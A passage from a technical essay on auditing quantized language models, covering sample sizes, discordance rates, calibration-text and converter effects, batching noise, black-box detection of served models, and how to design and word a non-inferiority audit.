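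The exception is the GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 PIQA questions against a requirement of 2,010. That requirement assumes a discordance rate of 13.0%, the median for 4-bit GPTQ builds in the collection, and 1,838 questions would be enough if the rate were under 11.9%. The shortfall is larger for an equivalence test, which would need about 1,890 questions even at the lower quartile of discordance. But 13% is probably far too high for PIQA. The 2024 study found 3% to 6%, and Qamar and colleagues found 2.7% to 4.8% for 4-bit builds of three models. At 6%, an equivalence test would need about 1,280 questions, so the GPTQ evaluation would also be large enough.

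At least in this sample, the developers ran enough items to support a claim about average accuracy, but they did not report the margin, the test or the records that others would need to check it. This weakens the charge that published evaluations of quantized models are generally underpowered. Having enough items does not mean that a build would pass the test, however. The item counts also pool several benchmarks, so they do not support a separate claim about each one or rule out a large loss on a small benchmark such as IFEval.

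Singh discloses that the number of undersized evaluations changed several times during the audit. The first pass found one of 12. A second reading of the protocol treated the largest difference each source reported as its declared margin, which raised the number to five. Removing the AWQ claim lowered it to four, where it stayed for ten days. Singh then withdrew the second reading, because a measured result is not a tolerance set in advance, and the number returned to one, now out of 11. A check also found two software faults that had selectively dropped comparisons, and fixing them raised the share of detectable differences in the leaderboard archive from 17.5% to 26.5%.

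Neither revision affects the finding that none of the 16 sources declared a margin or released matching records. The sources come from developers and vendors, who have the means and a commercial reason to run large evaluations. The finding provides little evidence about the checks that operators run privately before deployment. A check of a hundred items would fall short of every count in the table above.

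## From the tested checkpoint to the served model

For many quantized models, even a large and well-reported evaluation covers only the baseline. According to Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, developers usually evaluate the model at full precision, the compressed build "inherits the evaluation", and hardly anyone rechecks it. Ferrara objects that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact tested. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on documented evaluations, and a document that omits the precision may describe a version of the model that no user receives.

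The principle is sound, but an operator can't use it to estimate how wrong an inherited result is likely to be. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked versions of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that open on a stereotype, and measured the share of answers that challenged, corrected or declined it. At 4.0 bits per weight and above, that share stayed between 1.1 points below the baseline and 4.4 points above it. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in all four builds. An inherited evaluation would therefore have been roughly right at 4.0 bits and above but badly wrong at 2.8 bits and below. The essay instead reports that models volunteered stereotypes in 24% to 27% of open-ended answers across all the compression levels examined. Because that rate hardly changes with compression, it is weak evidence that compression causes the stereotyping.

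A build's name can also misstate its precision. Ferrara divided the size of the stored weights by the number of weights and found that two "3-bit" builds averaged 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, because the format keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. On the outcome just described, these builds belong with the 4-bit group.

### What calibration text does

Two builds can share a model, a method and a bit width and still contain different weights. GPTQ and AWQ both run a sample of calibration text through the model and use the resulting activations to decide how to round. GPTQ tries to keep each layer's output on that text close to the original. Take an output that adds two products, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0.12 and w₂ = 0.265, on the 4-bit scale of the earlier example, where c is 14. The file stores w₁ as 2, which the software reads back as 0.143, so the output is too high by 0.023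 × x₁. GPTQ compensates by lowering w₂, before rounding it, by

0.023 × Σx₁x₂ / Σx₂²

where the sums run over the calibration text. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal in that text, w₂ drops to 0.242 and the file stores 3. If x₁ was always half of x₂, w₂ drops only to 0.254 and the file stores 4. A real layer has thousands of weights per output, and each adjustment affects the ones after it. AWQ uses the text to choose which weights to scale up, while NF4 needs none.

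Ferrara argues that better compression won't by itself preserve fairness, because calibration text is chosen to preserve capability and carries no signal about bias. This is only partly convincing, since GPTQ is designed to reproduce the original layer's outputs rather than to optimize benchmark scores, and a closer copy should preserve good and bad behavior alike. The concern is more serious for behavior that ordinary calibration text seldom triggers, such as refusing a dangerous request.

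### Five draws of the same text

Singh tested how much the choice of sample matters when the source of the text stays the same. Each draw consisted of 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. GPTQ and AWQ received identical passages in identical order, and each produced a 4-bit build. Singh repeated this for five draws and four models, and scored every build on MMLU and GSM8K. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two methods' average scores, and the range is the distance between a method's best and worst draw, all in points:

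| Model | Benchmark | Gap | GPTQ range | AWQ range | Better method changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | yes |
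| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | yes |

In five of the eight comparisons, the better method depended on the draw. Singh had decided in advance that three would be enough to support the hypothesis.

The GSM8K half of this result is weak because Singh used only 1,000 items and the two methods disagreed on 18% to 29% of them. If a method's five builds were equally accurate over the whole population of such problems and disagreed with one another just as often, their scores on 1,000 items would still span about 1.6 paired standard errors on average. The observed ranges average about 2, so sampling noise could account for most of them. The MMLU evidence is firmer because that test has 14,042 items. For each model, the larger of the two methods' ranges was between 5.5 and 17.5 standard errors, far more than the choice of questions could produce, and the better method changed for two of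 the four models.

Averaging over draws made the ranking more stable. When Singh resampled both the draws and the items, the method with the better five-draw average kept its lead in more than 95% of resamples in six of the eight comparisons. Five draws are too few to establish that averaging over five is generally enough for a stable ranking.

*When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) reports less variation among 3-bit GPTQ builds from four draws per model. The standard deviation of their average accuracy over ten tasks was 0.13 points for Llama-2-7B, 0.24 for Mistral-7B and 0.56 for Qwen3-1.7B. Averaging over ten tasks hides some of the variation. If the tasks varied independently, the standard deviation on a single task would be about three times as large, or 0.4 to 1.8 points. This overlaps with the standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.7 points implied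 by Singh's GPTQ ranges on MMLU.

Singh also discusses two 2024 studies that seem to conflict. Williams and Aletras found that the calibration text substantially affects scores, while Paglieri and colleagues found that newer models were robust to it, even when it was random punctuation. Singh replies that neither study measured the gap between two methods, and that two fairly stable methods can still swap ranks if the gap is small. That is a fair point about rankings, but it doesn't explain why GPTQ's score on one model varied by 6.4 points.

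The choice of calibration text can shift the average score as well as the spread. In *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026), 4-bit models calibrated on passages selected to cover the dimensions with extreme activations scored higher on MMLU than those calibrated on random passages, by 1.1 to 1.6 points under GPTQ and 1.2 to 1.5 points under AWQ.

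For an audit, one checkpoint is therefore a sample of one from all the checkpoints that the same recipe could produce. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the true loss from one calibration draw to another. The standard error for a claim about the recipe is then

√(σ_c² + ρ/n)

For Llama-3.1-8B under GPTQ, a range of 4.0 points over five draws suggests a σ_c of about 1.7. At a discordance rate of 10%, a full run of MMLU measures the loss of one build to within ±0.5 points, but the average loss of the recipe only to within ±3.4. As with a single template, more items barely narrow the second interval. A user who downloads the audited file needs only the first interval. An operator who quantizes the model again with the same settings gets a new draw, and the old audit gives only a rough estimate of its loss.

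### One checkpoint, four converters

A checkpoint often passes through a converter, a program that rewrites a model for the software on a particular phone or server. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five models with ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. Four classify images and the fifth classifies the sentiment of a sentence. None generates text, so the rates below are not estimates for a large language model.

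All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every decision of the original model, on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. 8-bit quantization, for which each converter has its own recipe, did change decisions. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the ONNX Runtime recipe changed 4.1% of decisions but lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points, because it introduced 114 errors and corrected 102. Two builds made with that recipe from different calibration images disagreed on 3.4% of images, almost as often as a build disagreed with the original.

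EfficientNet, a smaller network, lost 9 points of accuracy with ExecuTorch's 8-bit recipe and 84 with TensorRT's. Both builds started from the same weights and would be labeled INT8.

Rane also found a way to detect whether conversion has changed a model's decisions that takes little compute. Before converting, Rane picked the 200 inputs on which the original model's top two probabilities were closest. Of the converted models, 46 changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set. All 46 changed at least one decision on the 200 selected inputs, but four changed none on 200 random inputs. Because the check deliberately uses cases that the original model barely decided, it can show that decisions changed but not whether the converted model is worse.

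### Other requests in the batch

A server usually processes several requests together, as a batch. Under some forms of quantization, the answer to one request then depends on which others are in its batch. Abbas and colleagues scored 500 HaluEval questions with six small models and changed only how the questions were grouped into batches. With LLM.int8(), rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers. At 16 bits it changed at most 0.6%, and with NF4 at most 0.4%. Repeating the same arrangement changed no answers, so the 8-bit models were deterministic for a given arrangement.

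Padding had a similar effect. Software pads short inputs with filler so that all inputs in a batch have the same length, and the model is supposed to ignore the filler. Padding a question that ran alone changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit answers in the three models tested, but at most 0.4% of the 16-bit answers and 0.2% of the NF4 answers.

LLM.int8() looks at the whole batch to select the dimensions it keeps at 16 bits, so that step seemed a likely cause of the dependence on batches. Abbas and colleagues switched it off, and the dependence remained in five of the six models. In the sixth, the change damaged the model too much for the test to be informative. When they instead kept practically all activations at 16 bits, the dependence fell to the level of the unquantized models. Rounding the activations is therefore enough to cause it. The shape of a batch affects the order in which the hardware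 adds numbers, and therefore the last digits of the result. If an activation scales to 30.499 in one batch and 30.501 in another, rounding turns a difference of 0.002 into a difference of 1, which is passed on to the later layers. NF4 rounds only the weights, which are the same in every batch.

In each model, rearranging the batches changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as 8-bit quantization did. An auditor who runs the original and quantized models in different batches therefore can't tell whether quantization caused a particular answer to change.

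The net change in refusals was more stable than the individual replies. For SmolLM2-1.7B, Abbas and colleagues generated 8-bit replies to the 520 AdvBench requests in two orders. Only 4% of the replies were identical across the two orders, compared with 92% at 16 bits. The refusal detector classified 35 requests differently, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. But in both orders the refusal rate was higher than at 16 bits, by 9.2 and 10.0 points. Batching therefore adds discordant items that mostly cancel in the net change but reduce statistical power.

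Abbas and colleagues recommend running one request at a time, or at least using the same batches and padding at every precision. The first option suits a model that will run on a phone. On a busy server, the batches depend on other customers' traffic, so no audit can reproduce them exactly. Nobody has shown how large the effect is in models with more than two billion weights, where fewer answers may be close calls. However, Kübler and colleagues tried lossless changes of software and hardware on a larger model, and these flipped up to 2.8% of its answers.

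### Checking a served model from outside

A customer who uses a model through a commercial interface cannot see its file or settings and has to infer them from its answers. The natural check is to run a benchmark and compare the score with the published one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this check by running five models and their FP8 versions themselves. On MMLU, the FP8 versions scored between 0.46 points lower and 0.03 points higher than the originals. At a discordance rate of 9%, even a full run of MMLU with paired results would detect a 0.46-point loss only about 44% of the time.

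The gaps were wider on some other benchmarks. The FP8 version of Llama-3-8B scored 5.2 points lower on MATH, and the FP8 version of Llama-3-70B scored 3.7 points higher on a subset of GPQA, a difference of about seven questions. Some of these figures are doubtful. For two of the small models, all four FP8 runs produced identical scores on all three benchmarks with written answers, which independent runs at a temperature of 0.5 would almost never do.

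Benchmarks are poor at identifying a quantized model because a good quantized model scores like the original. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell the original model's text from a quantized model's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Checking for exact matches also failed, because it would flag every provider. With random word choice switched off, none of the replies that various commercial services gave to 100 prompts exactly matched those of a local copy.

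Statistical tests on the distribution of outputs are more sensitive. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts once to the service and 100 times to a trusted local copy. They score every reply by how unexpected its words are under the local model, then rank the service's reply among the local ones. If the two models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly across the prompts, and a standard test can detect departures from this.

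They compared this rank test with two others under the same budget of 100 queries to the service. One, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how far apart two sets of replies are, character by character. The other, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, compares the two sets of scores without matching them by prompt. The figures below are not power itself but power averaged over every possible mixture, from a service that never uses the quantized model to one that always does:

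| Quantized model | Rank test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

A test that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would average 0.05. So 100 queries are often enough to detect a 4-bit model, but for most of the 8-bit models they do barely better than chance. Detection also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of a model with 0.6 billion weights was detected in 42% of replies to a prompt with many almost equally likely answers. With a more predictable prompt the figure was 6%, about the same as the false-alarm rate.

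Such tests do find differences in real services. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier study by Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama services it audited deviated from the reference weights. When Zhu and colleagues compared services with a local copy, the rank test rejected equality in 96% and 99% of trials for two providers of Llama-3.2-3B, but in only 9% for a copy on a different graphics card.

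But a difference may be harmless and may not come from quantization. For Mistral-7B on one service, the MMD test rejected equality in every trial because each reply was missing a space at the start. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%. Like the discordance rate, these tests show only that something has changed, so a customer who suspects the model is making more mistakes still needs scored items to check.

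Providers have the same difficulty, even though they can test their own systems directly. Anthropic's September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, concerns faults in serving software, not quantization. The company's engineers normally check changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group. These evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

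An intermittent fault is especially hard to find this way because averaging dilutes its effect. A fault that lowers accuracy by 20 points on 1% of requests lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. Even at the 2.8% discordance rate of a harmless hardware change, an auditor would need about 55,000 items to detect that loss with 80% power. An evaluation on a separate test server would miss the fault if it arose only in production. Anthropic's remedies were to use evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken implementations and to evaluate its production systems continuously.

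## Designing an audit for a stated claim

An evaluation can reliably separate good builds from damaged ones only if its designer has a particular claim in mind. Suppose a company whose product answers students' multiple-choice questions wants to replace its 16-bit model with a 4-bit build, as long as the build is not much less accurate. Before running the first item, the designer makes nearly every choice that determines whether the audit can support the claim that the 4-bit build is not much less accurate.

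### From the claim to the number of items

The claim must specify which population of questions it covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two in its February 2026 statistical guide, AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so a difference between two models can be significant on the benchmark but not in the wider population.

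The company cares about questions that students have yet to ask, so its claim must extend beyond MMLU-Pro. It uses the benchmark as a stand-in for those questions, but there is no formula for how closely the two resemble each other. If the company claimed only that the build does well on MMLU-Pro, it could apply a finite-population correction, which would lower the standard error by 16% for a sample of 3,500 of the 12,032 items.

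The auditor next sets the margin. Suppose the best 16-bit model that fits in the same memory scores four points below the baseline, and the company will accept half that loss. The margin is then two points. A gain would do no harm, so the auditor chooses a non-inferiority test at the 5% level.

The number of items an audit needs depends on the discordance rate, which the auditor can look up or measure. Published rates are only a rough guide. For GSM8K, Singh found a lower quartile of 4.0% and an upper quartile of 19.8%, which correspond to 619 and 3,068 items at a two-point margin. The rate also varies with the settings. Singh's five MMLU-Pro comparisons have a median rate of 5.3%, but Kübler and colleagues measured 20.6% for a 4-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B on a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answers. An auditor who planned for the lower rate would have about a quarter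 of the items needed if the actual rate were the higher one.

A pilot run with the product's own settings is safer. Suppose 16 of 200 pilot items are discordant, or 8%. The upper end of the 95% interval is 12.6%, and the auditor plans with that figure. The auditor also allows for a true loss of half a point, since few 4-bit builds lose nothing at all:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.126 / (0.02 − 0.005)² ≈ 3,460

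Rounded up, the audit needs 3,500 items. With a discordance rate of 8% and no true loss, the same formula gives 1,240, so the two allowances nearly triple the number of items. The pilot items can count toward the total if the auditor looks only at how many were discordant and not at how many were losses, because the auditor can't tell from the discordant count alone which model is ahead.

### Which items to run

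The auditor should draw a simple random sample of items, which every standard error given so far assumes. Running the first 3,500 items is easiest, but it can give an unrepresentative sample because many benchmarks are sorted by subject or source. The auditor should also record the random seed, so that nobody can suspect them of drawing several samples and choosing one.

Stratified sampling draws from each subject in proportion to its size. This guarantees that no subject is missing, but it improves precision very little because it removes only the variance between subjects. Even with the largest intraclass correlation that Kotawala found on MMLU-Pro, 0.036, the standard error would fall by less than 2%. If the auditor takes equal numbers from every subject, small subjects count for more than their share, and the result describes a different population unless the auditor reweights it.

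Only discordant items help show which model is better, so an auditor may prefer items that are likely to change. Choosing them by the baseline's score is a serious mistake. Suppose the auditor in the hundred-item audit with five losses and four gains had kept only the 70 questions that the baseline answered correctly. This would have kept all five losses but removed all four gains. Five losses out of five have a one-sided p-value of 3.1%, so the auditor would report significant damage caused entirely by the selection.

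Kübler and colleagues avoid this by selecting for instability. They ran the unquantized Llama-3.1-8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 items on which it was right every time or wrong every time. They removed these stable items and checked how many discordant items survived:

| Build | Discordant, all 12,032 items | Discordant, 6,807 kept items | Share kept |
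|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 | 2,116 | 86% |
| FP8 cache | 1,864 | 1,662 | 89% |

Removing 5,604 items from 12,032 leaves 6,428, not the 6,807 that Kübler and colleagues report. Their discordance rates for the trimmed set, 31.1% and 24.4%, match 6,807, so they apparently removed only 5,225 items, and either the count of stable items or the description of the filter is wrong. The 379-item discrepancy hardly affects the main result. A random sample of 6,807 items would have kept only about 57% of the discordant ones.

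Trimming reduces the total work only for an auditor with many builds to test. The ten preparatory runs took 120,320 answers, and each later run saves 5,225, so the savings match the preparatory work after about 23 later runs. The list of stable items is also specific to one model, and different items may be stable for another.

Trimming also changes what the accuracy difference means. If the removed items contribute no net change, a loss on the trimmed set is 12,032/6,807 = 1.77 times the loss on the full benchmark. A two-point margin on the full benchmark therefore becomes 3.5 points on the trimmed set, and an auditor who forgets to convert it will reject acceptable builds. The trimmed audit can't check whether the removed items contribute no net change. For the 4-bit build, the removed items included 356 discordant ones, or 3.0% of the benchmark. These were probably a mixture of losses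 and gains, but if all were losses, the true loss would be three points larger than the trimmed result implies.

An auditor who needs the loss on the full benchmark can keep the stable items but sample them at a lower rate, and weight their results up to compensate. With the rates observed for the 4-bit build, the best design samples stable items about half as often as the others and needs only about 10% fewer items than a simple random sample of the same precision. Most of the saving from trimming therefore comes from assuming that the removed items don't matter. That assumption is reasonable in a search for bugs, where any loss is a warning, but not in a non-inferiority test.

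### Items or templates

The company's product uses five fixed prompts, so its auditor can run 700 of the 3,500 items under each, giving both models the same prompt on each item. The result is the average loss over those five prompts, and the template interaction adds no uncertainty to it.

A developer who publishes a build for general use has a harder problem, because users will write their own prompts. Suppose the developer has the capacity for 6,000 evaluations per model, and can run either 6,000 items under one template or 1,200 items under five templates. The variance formula for template effects gives the standard error of the average loss over the whole template family. Nobody has measured the formula's inputs for a large model, so the values here are assumptions: σ_t = 1 point, σ_a² = 0.04 and σ_e² = 0.06, which together imply a discordance rate of 10%.

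one template: √(0.01² + 0.04/6,000 + 0.06/6,000) = 1.1 points

five templates: √(0.01²/5 + 0.04/1,200 + 0.06/6,000) = 0.8 points

If σ_t is zero, the order reverses, with 0.4 points for one template and 0.7 for five. The two designs are equally precise when σ_t is about 0.6 points. Other ways to spend the same budget do better:

| Design | σ_t = 1 point | σ_t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 items, one template | 1.1 | 0.4 |
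| 1,200 items, each under five templates | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 items, each under three templates | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 6,000 items, each under one of five templates | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last design assigns each item at random to a single template. It is at least as precise as the others in both columns because it spreads the evaluations over as many items as possible and over several templates. Repeating an item under a second template is less informative than running a new item under that template, so if the benchmark is large enough, the developer should not repeat items just to cover more templates. GSM8K, with 1,319 items, is too small, so the developer can use the full budget only by repeating items.

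With one template, the developer would report a standard error of 0.4 points whether the correct figure was 0.4 or 1.1. If the developer divides the items among five templates, they can calculate a loss for each template and divide the standard deviation of the five losses by √5. The resulting standard error includes the interaction. Because there are only five values, the one-sided 95% limit uses a multiplier of 2.13 instead of 1.645. With three templates the multiplier would be 2.92, which is a reason to use more than the minimum of three that Zhuang and colleagues recommend.

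### Scoring and records

The plan should fix the scoring rule as exactly as it fixes the items, including how the software extracts an answer, how long a reply may be, and how to treat a reply with no recognizable answer. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to score all models by the same criteria and to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. For a quantization audit, that sample should include both models' replies to items on which their scores differ, since a scoring error that affects only one model can look like a loss of accuracy from quantization.

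The network is more flexible about prompts. An evaluator measuring each model's best performance may give each one the prompt that suits it best. Doing so would invalidate most quantization audits, which need the same template for both models.

The auditor should keep the exact checkpoint, software version and settings, and, for each item, its identifier, the template, the full output of both models and both scores. With the full outputs, someone who later finds a fault in the scoring rule can rescore the audit without rerunning the models.

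### Adding items in stages

Adding items to a small audit and retesting whenever the result is unclear increases the error rate. A two-sided 5% test repeated after each of five equal batches falsely flags about 14% of harmless builds. In a non-inferiority audit, the same practice passes too many bad builds. An auditor who kept adding items and retesting without limit would eventually pass even a build whose true loss equals the margin.

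Stopping early to reject a build can't create a false pass, so the company's auditor can start with 100 items, stop if the build has collapsed, and otherwise continue to 3,500 with no adjustment.

The auditor can also allow an early pass by dividing the 5% error rate between planned looks, for example 1% after 1,750 items and 4% at the end. The multipliers for the upper limit are then 2.33 and 1.75 instead of 1.645. At a discordance rate of 8%, the build passes at the first look if its observed loss is at most 0.4 points, and the company saves half the computation. But the full audit needs about 9% more items to keep its power at the final look. More refined rules for dividing the error rate require fewer extra items.

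If auditors can't know in advance when they will look at the results, as on a public leaderboard that changes every week, the threshold has to hold at every possible stopping time. In Kotawala's analysis, this "anytime-valid" testing roughly doubled the threshold and left one more of nine MMLU-Pro comparisons unresolved. Two or three planned looks are better for an audit with a fixed budget.

### Several builds or several benchmarks

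Suppose the company tests six candidate builds and will ship any that passes. If all six had a true loss equal to the margin and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The Bonferroni correction tests each build at 5%/6 = 0.83%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5% but requires about 69% more items per build. Holm's method, which is never less powerful than Bonferroni, compares the smallest p-value with 5%/6, the next with 5%/5 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Kotawala also considers the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. It suits a first screening of many builds but not the final decision to ship one.

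The build that scores best among six probably did so partly by luck, so its measured loss is too low. Testing that build again on new items gives an unbiased estimate.

With several benchmarks, the correction for multiple testing depends on the claim. If the company wants to say that one build is within the margin on all of six benchmarks, it can test each at the full 5% level. A build with an unacceptable loss on any benchmark must still pass that benchmark's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, with 80% power on each benchmark and independent results, a good build passes all six only 26% of the time. To restore 80% power overall, each benchmark needs about 1.9 times as many items. A claim about average accuracy over the six avoids this problem, but the average can look acceptable despite a large loss on one benchmark.

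### What to register and what to report

Zhuang and colleagues propose five lines to write down before an audit, and Singh proposes five for the published result:

| Zhuang and colleagues, before the run | Singh, in the report |
|---|---|
| Whether the result refers to one split or to all items pooled, with the number of items | The margin, declared in advance |
| The error rate and the power | A paired equivalence test at that margin |
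| An upper bound on the discordance rate, with its justification | The discordance rate beside the net change |
| The minimum detectable effect that follows | The number of items run beside the number required |
| A promise to keep per-item results, and a rule for revising the discordance rate | The per-item results themselves |

The lists complement each other. Zhuang and colleagues' list has no margin, so an auditor could follow it perfectly and still be unable to say that a build is good enough. Singh's list has a margin but doesn't require the auditor to commit to a discordance rate, so the required number of items is easy to adjust afterwards.

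The revision rule raises the minimum detectable effect if the upper 95% bound on the observed discordance rate exceeds the planned rate. Zhuang and colleagues would describe any observed effect below the resulting minimum as "not power-distinguishable at this sample size". This description is better than calling the effect small, but less informative than a confidence interval.

Singh applies the reporting standard to a comparison of GPTQ and AWQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K items. An ordinary report would give only the two accuracies, 74.28% and 73.70%. Singh adds that 17.7% of items were discordant and that a two-point margin requires 2,730 items, or about 3,780 with the correction for equivalence tests. Singh also gives a 95% interval for the difference, from −2.24 to +1.34 points, but does not report the result of an equivalence test, which would need the 90% interval.

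Neither list covers the choice of items, the scoring rule, how to interpret an inconclusive result, or templates, although Zhuang and colleagues recommend templates elsewhere. A plan for a real audit should add all four.

Official guidance is broader and less exact. NIST released a draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and divides them into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST wants evaluators to document what they are measuring and how they will use the results, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims beyond the benchmark's scope.

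Two passages of NIST's draft, quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), are relevant to quantization audits. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results along with totals, and warns that prompt format can cause variation that the statistical analysis does not account for. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and have evaluators run every task several times and vary the prompts systematically.

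The international network, whose document builds on NIST's draft, adds that evaluators can use a power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough items, and that they should weigh the number of items and repeated trials against their budget. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. It also treats the interpretation of results as out of scope, so an auditor still has to decide how much loss from quantization is acceptable.

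### Wording the result

With one-sided 95% limits, the company's audit passes if the upper limit on the loss is below two points, fails if the lower limit is above two points, and is otherwise inconclusive. The following statements would suit each case.

For a pass:

> On 3,500 randomly drawn MMLU-Pro questions, divided among the product's five prompts, the 4-bit build missed 154 that the baseline answered correctly and correctly answered 133 that the baseline missed. Its accuracy was 0.6 points lower, and the data rule out a loss of more than 1.4 points, so the build meets the two-point margin set before the run. This result applies to the listed checkpoint, software and settings.

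For a failure:

Under the same design, the build lost 250 correct answers and gained 110, which lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points. The data rule out a loss of less than 3.1 points, so the build does not meet the two-point margin.

For an inconclusive audit:

> With the same design, the build lost 190 correct answers and gained 141. Its accuracy was 1.4 points lower than the baseline's, and the data are compatible with losses from 0.5 to 2.3 points. The build is less accurate, but the audit does not establish whether the loss is within the two-point margin.

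The company must decide before the run what it will do if the result is inconclusive, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat "not shown to be unacceptable" as a pass. It might keep the 16-bit model, try an 8-bit build, or run a larger audit on fresh items. Inconclusive results are common when the true loss is close to the margin. With a discordance rate of 8%, this design would pass a build with a true loss of half a point 93% of the time. It would pass a build with a true loss of 1.5 points only 27% of the time, even though the company considers that loss acceptable, and nearly all the remaining audits would be inconclusive. If the company would regret losing such a build, it should use more items from the start.
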